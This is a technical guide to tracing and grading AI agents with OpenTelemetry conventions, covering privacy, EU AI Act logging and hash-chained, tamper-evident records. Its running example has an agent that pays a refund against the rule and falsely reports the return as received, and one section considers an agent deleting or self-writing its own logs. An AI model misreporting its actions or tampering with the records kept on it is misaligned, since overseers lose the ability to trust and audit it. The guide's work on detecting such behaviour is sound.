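Tokens can also be counted twice, because OpenTelemetry recommends recording token counts on agent spans as well as on model calls. If the shop's instrumentation put the run's totals (2,094 input and 178 output tokens) on the agent span, a dashboard that added up the counts on all six spans would show double the true figures.

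### Passing the trace identifier to other programs

Within a single process, the instrumentation generates the trace identifier when the run starts and copies it, along with the parent span's identifier, to each new span.

Another process has to receive both values from its caller. Under W3C Trace Context, a web standard, the caller sends them in a request header named `traceparent`:

```text
00-7c1e09d2a4b85f3360e1f7a2c9d84b15-a3f05c7719be2d46-01
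```

The first field is the version of the standard. The second is the trace identifier, the third is the identifier of the caller's span, and the last indicates whether the caller is recording the trace. If the shop's payment service reads this header, it can start its own span with the same trace identifier and record the agent's tool span as the parent.

Both programs have to take part for their work to appear in one trace. For example, Cloudflare's gateway, which sits between an application and its model providers, accepts a trace identifier and a parent span identifier in two custom headers. If the application leaves them out, the gateway generates a new trace identifier, so the model call ends up in a separate trace and the shop would have to match the two by time.

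The same problem arose with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools that run in other programs, known as MCP servers. The agent and the server produced separate traces, with nothing to connect them. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions for MCP, the agent sends the trace context in the metadata of its request. The conventions don't rely on a web header because a local server may communicate through a pipe instead of over the web.

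An MCP tool call has two spans, a `CLIENT` span for the agent and a child `SERVER` span for the server, both named after the method and the tool, such as `tools/call lookup_return`. Besides the usual tool attributes, MCP spans can have `mcp.method.name`, `mcp.session.id`, `mcp.protocol.version` and `jsonrpc.request.id`, which identifies a single request. According to Greptime, if other instrumentation already has a span for the tool call, the MCP instrumentation should add its attributes to that span instead of creating another. If the shop moved its returns database behind an MCP server, the refund run would therefore have seven spans, not eight.

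Delegation to another agent works the same way. Suppose the shop handed payments to an agent run by its bank. The shop's trace would have a `CLIENT` span for the invocation, and the bank's spans would appear beneath it if the bank used the header and shared its telemetry. Otherwise, the shop would see how long the bank's agent took but not what it did.

One conversation can also extend over several traces. If the customer writes again the next day, that request starts a new run with a new trace identifier, but the harness can give both runs the same `gen_ai.conversation.id`.

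### What the registry has no names for

The registry doesn't cover everything an investigator would need to know about the refund run. It has names for the system prompt, tool definitions, sampling settings, stop reasons and both model identifiers, but not for the model's reasoning effort, a guardrail's verdict, a human approval, or the history of a memory. `gen_ai.agent.version` can identify the shop's configuration as a whole if somebody changes the version number whenever the prompt or the harness changes.

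Automatic retries are easier to see in a trace. OpenTelemetry has separate conventions for web requests, which give each attempt its own span and record the number of resends in an attribute. If the shop also used instrumentation that follows them, a payment request sent twice would appear as two spans beneath `execute_tool pay_refund`.

For the rest, the shop can add attributes such as `shop.approval.employee_id` under its own prefix. Wang advises adding these without replacing any standard ones, so that general-purpose tools can still read the trace.

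Some of the gaps may close. *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation* (Krishnachaitanyakc, April 2026) proposed a separate planning operation, on the grounds that planning has its own duration, errors and child steps. By August, Wang was listing both planning and memory operations among the current conventions. A planning span makes it easier to find where an agent formed its plan, but the span can contain only the text the model returned.

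### Version history

OpenTelemetry published the conventions for generative AI as part of its general semantic conventions until mid-2026, so they shared version numbers with the conventions for databases and web requests. Greptime lists the changes up to v1.41, and Wang describes the subsequent move out of the general conventions.

| Version | Main changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| v1.37 | New message format; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
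| v1.38 | Event for evaluation results; tool definitions and details of tool calls; format for images and other media |
| v1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| v1.40 | Retrieval span; counts of cached tokens |
| v1.41 | Reasoning tokens; workflow span; tool's name in the tool span's name; separate agent spans for local and remote agents |
| v1.42 | Definitions move to a separate repository |

The change in v1.37 was the largest. Before it, instrumentation emitted a separate event for each message. In the refund run, the first model call has two input messages (the instructions and the customer's request) and one output message, which makes three events. The second call has five, because its input also includes the first tool request and its result, and the third has seven. The old format would have produced 15 events for this very short run, and an investigator would have had to put them in order.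 The new format needs one set of lists for each of the three model calls. Instrumentation can put the lists on the span or in a single event for each call, and the event can go to a separate store.

Some later changes are small but affect how an engineer reads a trace. Before v1.41, OpenTelemetry recommended recording a response identifier and the responding model on the agent span. The newer agent spans have neither, which makes sense because one run can include many responses from different models.

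The separate repository dates from 5 May 2026. Its introduction (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes the contents as an extension of the core conventions that covers model clients, MCP and individual providers. The move lets the conventions for generative AI change on their own schedule. It has also caused some confusion, because the old repository now marks the `gen_ai` definitions as deprecated. Wang explains that they are deprecated there only because they have moved, so teams don't need to stop using them.

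### Whether the conventions are stable

Articles from 2026 disagree about whether the conventions are still in Development or are now "Stable", OpenTelemetry's label for conventions that users can rely on. Business Tech Navigator reports that the working group has released a stable specification in the new repository. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, describes the conventions for chat and embeddings as mature and says only those for agents and tools are still in Development.

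OpenTelemetry's own pages contradict both. The overview page, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, has the status Development. On the page for model calls, the only attributes marked stable are `error.type`, `server.address` and `server.port`, which come from the project's general conventions. Every `gen_ai` attribute on that page, including the model's name and the token counts, is in Development.

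Those pages predate the move, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says that the project no longer maintains the old copies. Wang provides better evidence, having checked the new repository on 21 August 2026 and found that its conventions were in Development and that it had no official release. A stable specification released there in June would have been visible by then, so the claim of stability is almost certainly wrong for the period up to late August. The project could have published a release since, so a team that needs a firm answer should check the repository's list of releases.

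OpenObserve's distinction has some basis in practice, because the attributes for model calls have existed longer and more software supports them. But an attribute that is mature in this sense can still be renamed, as the provider attribute was in v1.37.

### What a change of names costs

When OpenTelemetry renames an attribute, queries for the old name can produce the silent zeros that Groves warns about. The registry lists several renamed attributes, including `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens`, which became `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, and `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens`, which became `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`. Values can change along with names. The provider xAI was `xai` under the old attribute and is `x_ai` under the new one, so a team that updated only the attribute's name in its query would still miss those calls.

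A changed span name can do more harm in a grader than in a chart, because the grader may pass runs it should fail. Suppose the shop's check looks for spans named exactly `execute_tool`. Since v1.41, the span name has to include the tool's name after `execute_tool`, so the check would find no payments. If it treats "no payments" as "no improper payments", it will pass every run after the upgrade. A grader should return an error when an expected field is missing, and a pass only when the field's value is right.

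Old traces keep their old names, so a team that compares this year's agent with last year's has to query both sets of names or convert the older traces first.

The environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` gives users some control over when they switch to newer conventions. Instrumentation that used v1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old names by default. Setting the variable to `gen_ai_latest_experimental` makes the instrumentation emit the newest version it supports instead of the old one. Upgrading the instrumentation library therefore shouldn't break a dashboard unless the user has opted in.

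This setting has three limitations. First, OpenTelemetry's notice lists no value for emitting both old and new names during a transition, as its setting for web requests did, so the shop can't easily run old and new dashboards side by side. Second, the names that "latest" refers to can change. Once the shop has opted in, its next library upgrade can change the names again, and the only protection is to keep the library at one version and test before changing it. Third, each library has to implement the setting. OpenTelemetry added it to its Python utilities for generative AI in the same release as support for the v1.37 format. A library that ignores the variable will emit whatever names its developers chose, and a single trace may then contain names from several versions of the conventions.

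### Checking conformance with Weaver

Weaver is OpenTelemetry's tool for working with semantic conventions. The project keeps its definitions in structured files that list each attribute's name, type and status, and generates much of the documentation from them. In the new repository, Weaver also manages the dependency on the core conventions.

Because the definitions are machine-readable, Weaver can check real telemetry against them. A developer runs the agent and sends its telemetry to Weaver's live check, which looks up each attribute and reports unknown names, deprecated names and values of the wrong type. If the shop's harness emitted `gen_ai.system`, or recorded a token count as text, the check would flag it. A developer can run the check automatically before each release to catch a changed name before a dashboard goes blank.

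The repository also contains reference implementations, which are small example programs, and a matrix that shows how well the Python ones comply. A team choosing a library can use the matrix to see which spans each one supports.

Conformance covers only the form of a trace. The refund run would pass the live check with every name and type correct. A trace would also pass if its harness had mistakenly recorded "received" as the lookup's result.

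### OpenInference and OpenLLMetry

Other projects needed names before OpenTelemetry had settled on any. OpenInference, which Arize maintains, is a separate set of conventions that also runs on OpenTelemetry. Its spans travel over the same protocol and form the same kind of tree, but most of the attributes have different names:

| Information | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of step | `gen_ai.operation.name`, such as `chat` | `openinference.span.kind`, such as `LLM` |
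| Model | `gen_ai.request.model` | `llm.model_name` |
| Input tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | `llm.token_count.prompt` |
| Input text | `gen_ai.input.messages`, one structured list | `llm.input_messages.0.message.content` and similar, one attribute for each field |
| Guardrail check | No standard operation | The span kind `GUARDRAIL` |

OpenInference is ahead in some areas that matter for evaluation, since it has span kinds for guardrails and evaluators. Many vendors take part in OpenTelemetry, so a team that uses it is less dependent on any one of them. Translating a model's name or a token count between the two is simple. Messages are harder, because a converter has to rebuild a structured list from numbered attributes. OpenTelemetry has no exact counterpart to a guardrail span, so a converter may turn it into a generic step.

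OpenLLMetry, from the company Traceloop, is mainly a collection of instrumentation libraries. It covers providers such as Anthropic, Cohere and Amazon's Bedrock, and uses its own attributes, such as `traceloop.span.kind`, alongside the `gen_ai` names. It is moving towards the current OpenTelemetry names. A proposed change on GitHub would rename several attributes, and users would need to update any dashboard queries, alerts and processing rules that filter on the old ones.

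OpenLLMetry's library for Anthropic's models is called `opentelemetry-instrumentation-anthropic`, which looks like the name of an official OpenTelemetry package. The monitoring company Coralogix's setup instructions for this library set both the official opt-in variable and `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT`, Traceloop's own switch for content capture. A developer who set only OpenTelemetry's content switch might get traces with no messages.

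For a new project, the `gen_ai` names are probably the safer choice, because other tools are converging on them. A team that already uses OpenInference and depends on its guardrail spans has less reason to switch before the OpenTelemetry conventions have a release.

### Adoption by providers

At first, most instrumentation came from OpenTelemetry's contributors and monitoring companies. Companies that provide models and agents have since begun to export traces themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude Platform as a public beta. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that developers' existing monitoring tools can receive traces from the Messages API (through which programs call the models), Claude Managed Agents (which Anthropic hosts) and the Claude software development kits.

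Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can export traces, metrics and log events to any system that accepts OTLP. Tracing in Claude Code is in beta and off by default, and users must set two variables to turn it on. According to Anthropic's documentation, its spans connect each user prompt to the model requests and tool executions that followed. Anthropic's agents for Microsoft's office programs can send prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and document references to a system the customer runs, as described in *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector*.

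Salesforce has a similar feature for Agentforce, its platform for business agents. *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an export that conforms to OTLP and includes each turn, message, model call and action, along with scores and user feedback.

A provider can support OTLP without using the `gen_ai` names, so a team that receives traces from several providers should inspect a sample from each before writing one grader for all of them. According to Greptime, Datadog is one of the first commercial monitoring products with native support for the conventions from v1.37 onwards.

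A provider can also record only what happens on its own systems. In the refund run, it could supply spans for the three model calls. The lookup and the payment happen on the shop's computers, so those spans have to come from the shop's harness. When the provider runs a web search within a model call, its export could supply the detail the harness lacks, if it includes the searches and their results. For a complete trace, the shop would need both sets of spans and would have to pass its trace identifier to the provider to link them.

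## Privacy, legal duties and integrity of stored records

Grading a run usually requires its text, which is also the riskiest part of the record to keep. In the refund run, a grader needs the words "not received", but a harness that captures them will often capture the customer's messages too. Those could contain a home address, a card number, or an account of the illness that kept the customer from posting the parcel. Tool calls can also contain secrets, such as a payment service password that a developer carelessly passed as an argument.

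If the shop has customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most of this text. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for automated compliance checks, lists several questions that arise when a company adds a language model to its data processing. One is how data minimisation (processing only the personal data needed for a stated purpose) applies when an outside monitoring platform logs the model's inputs. Another is about transferring data abroad, if the model runs in a different country from the customer.

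How much data can justifiably be kept depends largely on the stated purpose. Possible future debugging would justify keeping almost anything. Checking that refunds followed the rule requires only an order number, a return status, an amount and some timestamps.

Turning off content capture leaves the text out of a trace but doesn't make the trace anonymous. The refund run's trace still includes the conversation identifier `conv_5512`, which the shop can presumably use to look up the customer.

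### Defaults for content capture

Besides the sensitivity of the text, OpenTelemetry's reasons for keeping content capture off by default are storage costs, regulation, and the need for separate access rules for operational data and user data. It gives application developers three options:

- Record no content.
- Record content as attributes on the spans. This suits systems with a manageable volume of data, if privacy rules don't apply or the telemetry store complies with them. OpenTelemetry's example is an environment used before release.
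- Store content elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this in production if the volume is a concern or the data is sensitive.

The shop could reasonably record content on the spans in its tests, where the customers are invented, and keep the content of live orders in a separate data store.

An instrumentation library can offer a hook for filling the separate store. The hook is a function that the shop writes and the library calls with the full messages and the span. It can upload the messages, record a reference to them on the span, and change the messages before the library records them. This makes it a good place to remove sensitive text. If the hook deletes a card number before uploading the messages, the number should reach neither the separate store nor the span.

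OpenTelemetry recommends that the hook work independently of the settings for content on spans, so turning those settings off may not stop the uploads. It also recommends calling the hook even for spans that the library discards through sampling, the practice of keeping only some traces to save money. The separate store may then hold messages that no trace points to. If a customer asks the shop to delete their data, a search through the traces will miss those messages. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had no common format for the references from traces to stored messages, so a grader written for one company's store may not find the text in another's.

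Tracing tools differ in what they store by default. Cloudflare, which runs a platform where developers can host agents, documents several ways to trace them. The Think framework and `wrapAISDK()`, a wrapper for a library that calls models, store no messages or tool data unless the developer asks for them. Flue, another framework, stores messages, system instructions, tool definitions, arguments and results unless the developer sets `content` to `false`. If the shop moved from Think to Flue without checking this setting, it would start storing its customers' messages, and no one would notice from the agent's behaviour. If it moved from Flue to Think without checking, its graders would no longer have messages or tool data to read.

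Think and the wrapper have one switch for messages, `storeMessages`, and another for tool arguments and results, `storeTools`. For the refund rule, turning on only `storeTools` works rather well. The trace would contain "not received" and the 240 dollars, but not the customer's messages, the reasoning or the final answer. A program could mark the run as failed on that evidence, but it couldn't tell whether the harness had passed the lookup's result to the model, because only the messages show that.

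Even with both switches on, Cloudflare warns that traces are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation", because it may truncate long messages, reasoning and tool results. It keeps traces for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan. If a customer disputed a refund two weeks later, the shop would have lost the trace unless it had exported it to its own storage.

### Redaction, hashing and restricted access

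Redaction removes or replaces sensitive text before storage. For structured data such as tool arguments, the safest method is usually to store only the fields on a permitted list. The shop could keep just the order number, amount, currency and status. Free text is harder to redact, because although software can find card numbers and email addresses fairly well from their regular form, names and medical details can appear in any sentence, and some will be missed.

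Redaction can also remove too much. A filter for phone numbers might delete a long order number, and the grader then couldn't tell whether an agent's lookup and payment calls concerned the same order. If the software instead replaces every mention of that number with the same placeholder, such as `ORDER_1`, the grader can still match the two calls.

The trace should also show that redaction took place. Otherwise, an investigator may think the model received a blank instead of the address. Bandara and colleagues list redaction among the facts that a trace captures about a model call.

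Hashing replaces a stored value with its hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and the calculation cannot practically be reversed. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tracing tool uses SHA-256, a standard hash function. Because the tool is for debugging, it also keeps a short preview beside each hash, which might begin with a name if the data comes from real customers.

Hashes work well for the refund rule because a return's status has only a few possible values. A grader can compute the hash of "received" and compare it with the stored hash, and the run fails if the two differ. For the same reason, a plain hash protects short values poorly. Anyone who can list the likely values of a field can hash each one and look for a match, which is feasible for order numbers, phone numbers and many email addresses. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so readers without the key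 can't do this. Because the shop has the key, the hashed values are still personal data under the GDPR when the shop holds them.

Restricting access keeps the text but limits who can read it. The shop could let all its engineers see timings and errors, give the automatic rule check the tool arguments and results, and let only two or three investigators open the full text. It would log each time they do. It can also delete the full text sooner than the timings, for example after thirty days rather than a year.

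If another company hosts an LLM judge, the shop discloses the customer's data to that company whenever it sends a trace, which raises the same questions as using an outside monitoring platform. The judge's written explanations may also quote the customer, so the shop needs to delete them along with the messages.

Bandara and colleagues propose a much stricter limit for compliance audits. In their design, a program with temporary, read-only credentials inspects only configuration data, never prompts or source code. It could confirm that the shop had logging turned on, but not that any particular refund was proper.

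The table compares what a grader could establish about the refund run under each approach:

| What the shop stores | The agent broke the rule | The model received "not received" | The final answer was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No content | No | No | No |
| Tool arguments and results only | Yes | No | No |
| Full text with personal details redacted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keyed hashes of each field | Yes, with the key | Only if the message has a separate hash of the result, in the same format | No |
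| Full text under restricted access | Yes, for readers with access | Yes, for readers with access | Yes, for readers with access |

A shop that wants to check one rule on live orders probably needs to store only tool arguments and results. Redacted text is the better choice if an LLM judge will also assess what the agent told the customer.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Some organisations will have a legal duty to keep logs. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems by risk, and its logging duties apply to high-risk systems. Bandara and colleagues give hiring, credit assessment, biometric identification and critical infrastructure as examples. An agent that pays refunds for an online shop almost certainly isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens the shop's job applicants could be.

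The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. It doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or reasoning. Instead, it defines the events by what people will use them for:

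- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

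A trace without content may not satisfy Article 12 for the screening agent. The trace would show every use of the system and the name of every tool. But the shop could hardly use durations and token counts to discover that the agent was rejecting older applicants, so the logs probably need at least some of the inputs and decisions.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. The retention period must be appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Cloudflare's tracing keeps logs for only seven days, so a company that used it for a high-risk system would have to export them.

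The duty to keep logs covers only those under one's own control, which matters a lot for hosted agents. If the screening agent runs entirely on the software company's servers, the shop may have few logs to keep. To monitor the agent, the shop would still need to see what it did, so it should agree on access to the logs before signing the contract.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

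Companies already sell software for meeting these duties. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe their own company's platform, which uses OpenTelemetry traces to assemble packages of evidence for Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), among others. Such a package could help a company find the right records for an auditor, but a vendor's description of its own product is weak evidence that a regulator would accept the package.

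### The ISO standard for AI system logging

Companies usually look to technical standards for the detail that a law leaves out. One international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system, according to ISO's summary. The summary covers AI systems in general and doesn't mention agents.

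The standard was close to publication in mid-2026. Voting on the draft closed on 11 February, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. In June, ISO listed the standard as "Under publication", with up to seven weeks of production left, so it should have come out by August. But in September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft. That page may have been out of date, and ISO's catalogue is the better source for the current status.

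DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute, refers to a final European draft based on the 2026 international text. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives 14 June 2027 as the European version's publication date, less than six months before the duties for hiring systems begin.

The Act gives companies a reason to wait for the European version. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a harmonised European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following the standard meet the requirements it covers. Until then, companies can still use ISO/IEC 24970 as guidance, but without this legal advantage.

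### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

A trace is much better evidence if the agent couldn't have changed it. The refund agent has only two tools, and neither can write to the log. But a coding agent that runs commands on a computer could accidentally delete its log while clearing out old files, if its harness keeps the log in the agent's working folder. An investigator who found the log missing couldn't easily tell whether the agent had meant to hide something.

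The harness should send each record to a separate program, using credentials that the agent's tools can't access. OpenTelemetry's Collector, which receives telemetry and forwards it to storage, can do this on another machine. The storage should accept new entries from the harness but reject changes to old ones.

The harness should also record each tool call when it executes the call. If the agent instead used a tool to log its own actions, the log would be one more report by the agent. In the refund run, the agent might well have logged, again, that the return was confirmed.

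It also matters when the harness writes the record. OpenTelemetry libraries normally export a span only after the step has ended. If the harness crashes while the payment service is moving the money, the customer may receive 240 dollars and the trace may contain no payment. AgentTrace logs one event before the method runs and another afterwards, which would at least show that a payment had begun, provided the first event left the machine before the crash.

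Records from other systems provide a further check. The payment service keeps its own ledger, which neither the agent nor the harness can edit. If the ledger and the trace show different amounts for the same payment, an investigator knows that one of them is wrong.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

An administrator can still edit the log later, even if the agent has no access to it. The shop may also have to convince an outsider, such as the customer's bank, that nobody has altered the log. Naik and colleagues argue that ordinary telemetry lacks durability and cryptographic verification, and their platform adds both with a hashed ledger of traces.

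A common way to build such a ledger is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. If *r*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. A simplified log of the refund run would give this chain:

```text
h1 = H(h0 ‖ "model call: requests lookup_return")
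h2 = H(h1 ‖ "lookup_return: not received")
h3 = H(h2 ‖ "model call: requests pay_refund")
h4 = H(h3 ‖ "pay_refund: 240 dollars, paid")
h5 = H(h4 ‖ "model call: final answer")
```

If someone at the shop later changes "not received" to "received" to make the payment look proper, an auditor can find the change by recalculating the hashes from the start. The result for the first entry will match the stored `h1`, but the result for the second won't match `h2`. The auditor could also detect that the lookup had been deleted, because `h3` was calculated from `h2`, and recalculating it from `h1` would give a different result.

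The auditor needs a copy of the latest hash that is kept outside the shop, because somebody who controls the whole log could also replace the hashes in it. The shop can send the latest hash to an auditor or a timestamping service at regular intervals. Each copy protects the whole history up to that point, since each hash depends on all the entries before it. Later entries aren't protected until the next copy is sent, so the intervals should be short.

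Deleting personal data, such as a customer's message, from a hash chain would break the chain. The shop can instead keep the message in a separate store and put only a hash of it in the chain. It should add a random value to the message before hashing, so that nobody can guess the text from the hash, and store that value with the message. When the customer asks for deletion, the shop deletes the message and the random value. The chain still passes verification and shows that a message existed, but nobody can read or grade the message any more.

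A hash can show that an entry hasn't changed since the software hashed it, but not that the entry was correct. Naik and colleagues therefore overstate what hashes can do when they describe cryptographic registers as a source of "immutable ground truth".

A chain also can't reveal an event that was never recorded. If the shop's instrumentation didn't cover `pay_refund`, the log would have four entries instead of five. Each hash would still follow correctly from the one before, so the auditor would find nothing wrong.

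### How to detect missing records

The OpenTelemetry post *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If the shop's recorder broke one night, that night would look the same as one without refunds.

Records can disappear at several points on their way to storage. *OpenTelemetry Troubleshooting*, by the monitoring company Uptrace, lists the application's instrumentation, the OpenTelemetry library that samples and batches the spans, the Collector, and the backend that stores them. Each can drop data without an error message, and Uptrace recommends checking them in that order. An engineer can start by printing the spans to the application's console, which takes about a minute and shows whether the application produces any.

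*Detecting Missing Telemetry Data Collected from an Instrumented Application* (Dasgupta, Vatsal and Khoiwal, 2024) proposes techniques to detect, locate and measure such losses, including in systems that use sampling and batching. Sampling complicates the problem because some spans are missing on purpose. A simple approach is for each stage to count the spans it receives, deliberately discards and passes on. If the library passed on 10,000 spans and the Collector received 9,400, the shop knows that it lost 600 between the two.

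Another approach is to compare the number of records received with the number expected. In an example from Wavefront, a monitoring product, a measurement normally arrives once a minute, and an alert is sent if at least two are missing in a five-minute window. Refunds don't arrive on a schedule, so the shop can't apply this to them directly. Its harness could instead send a small test record every minute through the same pipeline as the traces. If the test records keep arriving, a night with no refund records probably had no refunds.

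A steady signal doesn't rule out gaps within individual runs, but the structure of a trace can reveal some of them. In the refund run, the second model call has the stop reason `tool_calls`, which means the model requested a tool. If no tool span follows, either the harness didn't execute the call or the record of it is missing. This check works even without content capture, which would also let a grader look for a tool span with the identifier `call_02`. A span whose parent isn't in the trace is another sign of loss.

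None of these checks would catch a payment made outside the steps the harness records. To catch one, the shop has to compare its traces with the payment service's ledger. Every refund in the ledger should match one `pay_refund` span, and every completed span should match a refund. If the payment service saves the trace identifier it receives with each request, the shop can match the two without storing any customer text. A refund with no span could come from lost telemetry, a tool the instrumentation doesn't cover, or an employee who paid the customer by hand.

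The shop can also compare its model-call spans with the provider's bill. If the provider charged for many more tokens than the traces show, some calls probably went unrecorded. The shop can't recover lost text from either the bill or the ledger.

When a check finds a gap, the grader should mark the run as incomplete and leave it out of the pass rate, and the team should report the number of incomplete runs separately.

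## Attaching scores to traces in testing and production

A grader usually produces its score after the run has ended, often on a different machine, so the score needs its own record and a link back to the run. OpenTelemetry has defined an event for this, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, since v1.38.

### The evaluation event

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines six attributes for the event:

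| Attribute | Requirement level | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.evaluation.name` | Required | What the grader assessed, such as `Relevance` |
| `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` | Conditionally required, if applicable | The score as a number |
| `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label` | Conditionally required, if applicable | A word for the result, such as `pass` |
| `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation` | Recommended | The grader's reasons, in free text |
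| `gen_ai.response.id` | Recommended, if available | The identifier of the model response that the grader assessed |
| `error.type` | Conditionally required, if the evaluation failed | The kind of error, such as `timeout` |

The label should come from a small set of values, so that a dashboard can count how often each one occurs. The error type describes a failure of the grader, not of the agent. If an LLM judge times out, the shop learns nothing about the refund and shouldn't count the run as a failure.

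The event should have the graded span as its parent. In the refund run, the check of the refund rule grades the payment, so its event belongs to the payment's span:

```json
{
  "event_name": "gen_ai.evaluation.result",
  "trace_id": "7c1e09d2a4b85f3360e1f7a2c9d84b15",
  "span_id": "a3f05c7719be2d46",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.evaluation.name": "RefundPolicy",
    "gen_ai.evaluation.score.value": 0.0,
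    "gen_ai.evaluation.score.label": "fail",
    "gen_ai.evaluation.explanation": "pay_refund ran at 14:02:10 for order A-1182, but the latest lookup_return, at 14:02:06, had returned 'not received'."
  }
}
```

A grader that doesn't have the span's identifier can use the response identifier instead. This works when the grader scores a single model response, but it works poorly for the refund check, because a payment is a tool call and has no response identifier. The nearest substitute is the response identifier from the second model call, which requested the payment.

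A grader that scores the whole run would attach its event to the `invoke_agent` span. The shop should decide which span each grader uses, or a query for failed runs may miss the events attached to payment spans.

Because the event is separate from the span, a grader can add it days later without changing a finished trace. As of May 2026, though, OpenTelemetry's libraries for some programming languages didn't support events. The explanation is a recommended attribute, so a grader should record it by default. If a judge quotes the customer in its explanation, those words will be in the trace even if content capture is off.

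### What the event leaves out

The conventions have no attributes for the judge's model and version, the rubric (the written criteria), the evidence the judge received, or the meaning of the scale. OpenTelemetry acknowledges that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. It asks developers to document their labels, but that documentation isn't part of the trace.

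Suppose two teams at the shop grade the refund run and produce these results:

| | Support team | Finance team |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `RefundPolicy` | `RefundPolicy` |
| Value | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grader | LLM judge | Program |
| Evidence | The customer's request and the final answer | Tool arguments and results |
| Scale | 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance | Number of broken rules |
| Meaning | The run passed | The run failed |

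A dashboard would show two matching scores. The labels would conflict, with `pass` on one event and `fail` on the other, but they would not show the cause, which is that the support team's judge never received the result of the lookup.

Part of the trouble is that the event stores every score as the same kind of number. AG2, a framework for building agents, instead aggregates a grader's results according to their type, turning true-or-false results into a pass rate, numbers into a mean and percentiles, and text into counts for each value. Once the finance team has converted its count to 1.0, a reader can't tell which of these methods is right.

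Scores from a single grader can differ in the same way. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a ready-made LLM judge called `model_graded_qa`. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, this judge receives only the original input and the final answer by default. It would probably pass the refund run. If the tester sets `include_history`, the judge receives the full conversation and can find "not received" in it.

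The judge can also change while the score keeps the same name. If the tester doesn't specify a judge, Inspect uses the model under test. When a team compares two models with this setting, each model grades its own answers, so the difference between the scores reflects both the quality of the agents and the leniency of the judges.

The shop can fill the gaps with attributes of its own:

```text
shop.evaluation.grader    = refund_policy_check 2.1.0
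shop.evaluation.rubric    = refund-policy 2026-08
shop.evaluation.evidence  = lookup_return and pay_refund spans
shop.evaluation.scale     = 0 = fail, 1 = pass
```

Instrumentation can record an LLM judge's work more thoroughly, because that work is itself a model call. It can create a `chat` span with the model that responded, the sampling settings and, if content capture is on, the exact prompt, including the rubric and the evidence. This span should go in a separate trace so that the judge's tokens don't count towards the run's total, and the shop would add the span's identifier to the evaluation event.

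Other tools have made their own additions. TruLens' *Semantic Conventions* reserves the prefix `ai.observability` for concepts that OpenTelemetry doesn't define, including some about evaluation. A general-purpose dashboard won't recognise these names or the shop's.

Pull request 3336, from 2026, proposed a field for the outcome of a check. In the late January version, the GitHub user Nick-heo-eg called the new fields "judgment boundary" attributes and gave two examples: a content safety check that led to an automatic decision before the agent acted, and a cost limit that passed the decision to a person. Such a field would be useful because a verdict of "fail" doesn't show whether the shop blocked the refund or had already paid it.

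The proposal, which repeated an earlier one that had closed during a cleanup of the repository, was waiting for approval on 26 January. OpenTelemetry doesn't appear to have adopted it before the conventions moved to their own repository in May. The old registry lists four evaluation attributes that moved, for the name, value, label and explanation, but none for an outcome. OpenTelemetry could have adopted the proposal later in the new repository.

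### How Inspect records a test

Inspect avoids most of these gaps because the same software runs the agent, grades it and writes the log. UK AISI describes an evaluation as a task that combines a dataset of test cases, a solver that produces the answers (here, the agent) and a scorer. In Inspect, a test case is called a "sample", which is unrelated to sampling live traffic. Each attempt at a sample, including repeats, is an "epoch", so one epoch of one sample corresponds to a run.

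A log of the shop's refund tests would look roughly like this, using the main fields that UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists:

```text
eval       task refund_rules, version 4; model; git commit;
           package versions; scorers and their settings
plan       the agent and its settings
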